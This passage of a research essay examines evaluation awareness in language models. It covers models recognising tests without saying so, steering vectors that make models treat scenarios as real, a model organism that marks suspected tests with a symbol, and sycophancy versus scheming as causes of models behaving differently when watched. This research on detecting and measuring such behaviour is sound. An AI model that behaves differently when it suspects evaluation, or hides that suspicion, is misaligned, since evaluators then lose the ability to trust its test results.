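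The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned testing much more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. Anthropic found only modest effects on the model's behavior but thought the trend worth watching.

In November 2026, Anthropic used a different measure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic reported little in the system card about the direction or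 size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The 43 percent could include both transcripts where the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test and transcripts where it took a risk because it thought nothing was at stake.

### Knowing without saying

Even without steering, a drop in how often a model mentions testing is weak evidence that it has stopped recognizing tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that compare two Claude models.

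| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Counting only spontaneous mentions would have made evaluation awareness appear to have fallen by about four fifths. The model's answers when asked afterward are also an imperfect measure, because the question itself may introduce the idea of a test.

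Anthropic found hints of unspoken recognition in Sonnet 4.5 by exaggerating how it differed from Sonnet 4. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the two models' scores for the same token, the amplified score is

$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

For example, suppose a token that would begin a remark about testing scores 1 in the new model and −2 in the old one. With $\alpha = 1$, its amplified score is 1 + 3 = 4, so the model becomes much more likely to make the remark. In one honeypot, the amplified version of Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario a test, although the ordinary model didn't. This suggests that the ordinary model was already inclined to make the remark.

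Heidari and colleagues compared the internal representations of six open-weight models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, to the models' statements, using a probe built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts. In every model, the probe's best layer separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with a ranking score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, three times each, a judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies. The probe's readings correlated only weakly, below 0.19, with whether a reply contained such signs.

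The probe had little to predict because so few replies were positive. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in style and subject, so the probe may respond partly to those differences. Still, the steering results suggest that recognizing a test and talking about it are partly separate. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models toward "evaluation", the average score for stated awareness rose. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest increase was about 0.7 points in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. Steering toward "deployment" didn't consistently lower the score, but it was already close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can make a model talk about tests, while evaluators need a vector that does the opposite.

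The researchers also followed both Olmo 3 models through their training. The direction that separated tests from ordinary use was already present before the models were trained to follow instructions. It changed during the first stage of that training and then stayed almost the same, but steering along it affected the models' statements more strongly at each later stage. Later training seems to have changed how the models used the direction much more than the direction itself.

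### A symbol that replaces words

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that signals its evaluation awareness without talking about it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models called X100, which add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being tested. At first, the model reasoned at length about whether to use the symbol. They then trained it on replies edited to keep the symbol but remove the reasoning about tests. Their model responds to ordinary signs of a test, such as a multiple-choice format, whereas Hua and colleagues had taught theirs one special cue, any contact with a fictional company that evaluates models.

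The researchers gave the model a system prompt identifying it as an X100, then tried to change its use of the symbol. In some prompts, they also told it that the conversation was an evaluation, was a deployment, or was not an evaluation. They derived the steering vector from the original Qwen model, using Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts. The table shows how often the symbol appeared on four of the datasets.

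| Condition | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real users' messages (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statement or steering | 99.7% | 63.2% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Prompt: an evaluation | 99.9% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Vector toward evaluation | 99.9% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Prompt: deployment | 98.3% | 61.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Vector toward deployment | 90.6% | 37.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
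| Prompt: not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The strongest prompts generally changed the model's behavior more than the vector did, but telling the model that it was deployed had less effect than the vector on all 14 datasets where the researchers tried both. Donnelly and colleagues explain that a deployed model could still be under evaluation, since a developer can test a model that is already in use. Telling the model that the conversation was not an evaluation ruled out that possibility.

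The success of that last prompt looks more like acceptance than belief. On the general knowledge questions, the prompt moved the odds of the symbol from about 332 to 1 in favor to about 999 to 1 against. If the model had treated the statement as evidence, it would have had to consider the statement about 330,000 times more likely in ordinary use than in a test. But testers can easily write the same sentence, so it is poor evidence. The model more plausibly took it as an instruction about how to treat the conversation.

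The vector's effect is easier to reconcile with a change in confidence. On the general knowledge questions, the symbol still appeared 90.6 percent of the time, but the vector lowered its log odds by 3.5, about the same as the drop of 3.3 on harmful requests. This is roughly what we would expect if the vector shifted the model's prior and the obvious exam format still counted as evidence. The puzzles fit less well, since the drop there was only 1.0. These calculations use averages over many prompts, which can hide large differences between individual ones.

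This experiment also answers the objection about silence better than the type hints do. On the harmful requests, the trained model almost never mentioned testing, yet the vector still raised or lowered its use of the symbol, so the vector couldn't have worked mainly by suppressing talk of testing. The symbol also had no earlier connection with tests, so an evaluator's taste for tidy writing is unlikely to explain the result.

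However, the symbol is an imperfect measure of belief. It appeared mostly where the original model would have noticed a test-like format, not where it would have suspected the intent behind a request. In tasks that required tools, the symbol stayed rare even after the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation. The model may have learned something closer to marking quiz questions than marking tests in general.

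Researchers also can't yet use activations to check the result. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of method for predicting the symbol from activations recorded earlier in the reply, and none worked reliably. The vector that steered the symbol best predicted it no better than chance on a typical dataset (median ranking score 0.485). If evaluators used that vector as a probe after steering with it, they would mostly be measuring what they had added.

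### Changing what the model wants

A vector could also change how much a model cares about pleasing the testers without changing its belief about whether it is being tested. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that models sometimes behave differently under evaluation because they are trying to give researchers what they seem to want. The usual explanation for this difference is scheming, in which a model hides its real goals to protect them.

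To compare sycophancy and scheming as motives, the researchers chose features in GPT-OSS-20B that were active on text about each one. The sycophancy features involved questions such as how a reply would be rated, and the scheming features involved the risk of getting caught. A system prompt told the model to write type hints if it suspected an evaluation. Half of the programming tasks included a paragraph in the style of an AI researcher, and the other half included one in the style of an ordinary user. Steering toward sycophancy raised the measure of evaluation awareness about as much as steering toward scheming did.

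That measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of type-hinted replies that were to researcher-style prompts, with recall $R$, the share of researcher-style prompts that received type hints:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A model that recognized half the researcher-style prompts and raised no false alarms would have $P = 1$ and $R = 0.5$. A model that wrote type hints every time would have $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$. Both would score 0.67, so a higher score can mean that steering made the model better at recognizing tests, or only that it made the model write more type hints. In either case, the result suggests that vectors built from talk of evaluators may contain an eagerness to please as well as a belief about the situation. Removing the eagerness could change a model's behavior while it was still sure it was being tested.

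Prompts alone don't reliably stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Baek and colleagues told several models that they were deployed and asked them whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models still said yes in 15 to 55 percent of cases, depending on the model and the style of the text. Text written in a researcher's style raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points.

### Separating a changed belief from silence

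An experimenter could improve on these experiments by training two copies of a model with opposite rules. One copy would add a symbol when it believed it was being tested, and the other would add the same symbol when it believed it was in ordinary use. Both would also learn not to talk about testing. The experimenter would then add the same vector, made before this training, to both copies.

| What the vector changes | Symbol that means "test" | Symbol that means "ordinary use" |
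|---|---|---|
| What the model takes its situation to be | Less common | More common |
| Only how readily it mentions tests | No change | No change |
| Its general liking for the symbol | Changes | Changes in the same direction |

The first pattern would rule out mere silence and most changes of style or character. Acceptance would still be possible, since a model treating the conversation as real for the sake of the task would use the symbols in the same way.

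The experimenter could separate acceptance from belief by asking for predictions that depend on whether the scenario is real. Suppose a steered model is managing the mine and has a web search tool. The experimenter could ask how likely a search is to find the mining company's website, or how likely an email to the village clinic is to reach a doctor. A model that believed the scenario should expect both to work, while one that had only accepted it should act as the mine's manager but predict that the search would find nothing, much as Bratman's planner budgets for the highest costs but bets on lower ones. These questions don't mention testing, so a vector that only suppressed that subject shouldn't affect the answers.

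The experimenter would need to ask the same questions about real companies, in case the vector simply made the model more optimistic. She could also let the search come back empty while the vector was still on. A model that really held the belief should then become more suspicious. If its answers didn't change, the vector would be fixing them regardless of the evidence.

Translating activations into words might provide another check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a description still mentioned a test after steering,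 that would suggest the vector had stopped the model from talking about the test without changing its belief. If the description no longer mentioned a test, the result would be harder to interpret, because the vector is part of the activation and the description might reflect the vector rather than the model's belief. Experimenters could reduce this problem by steering only while the model reads the scenario, then describing activations from later tokens, where they haven't added the vector.
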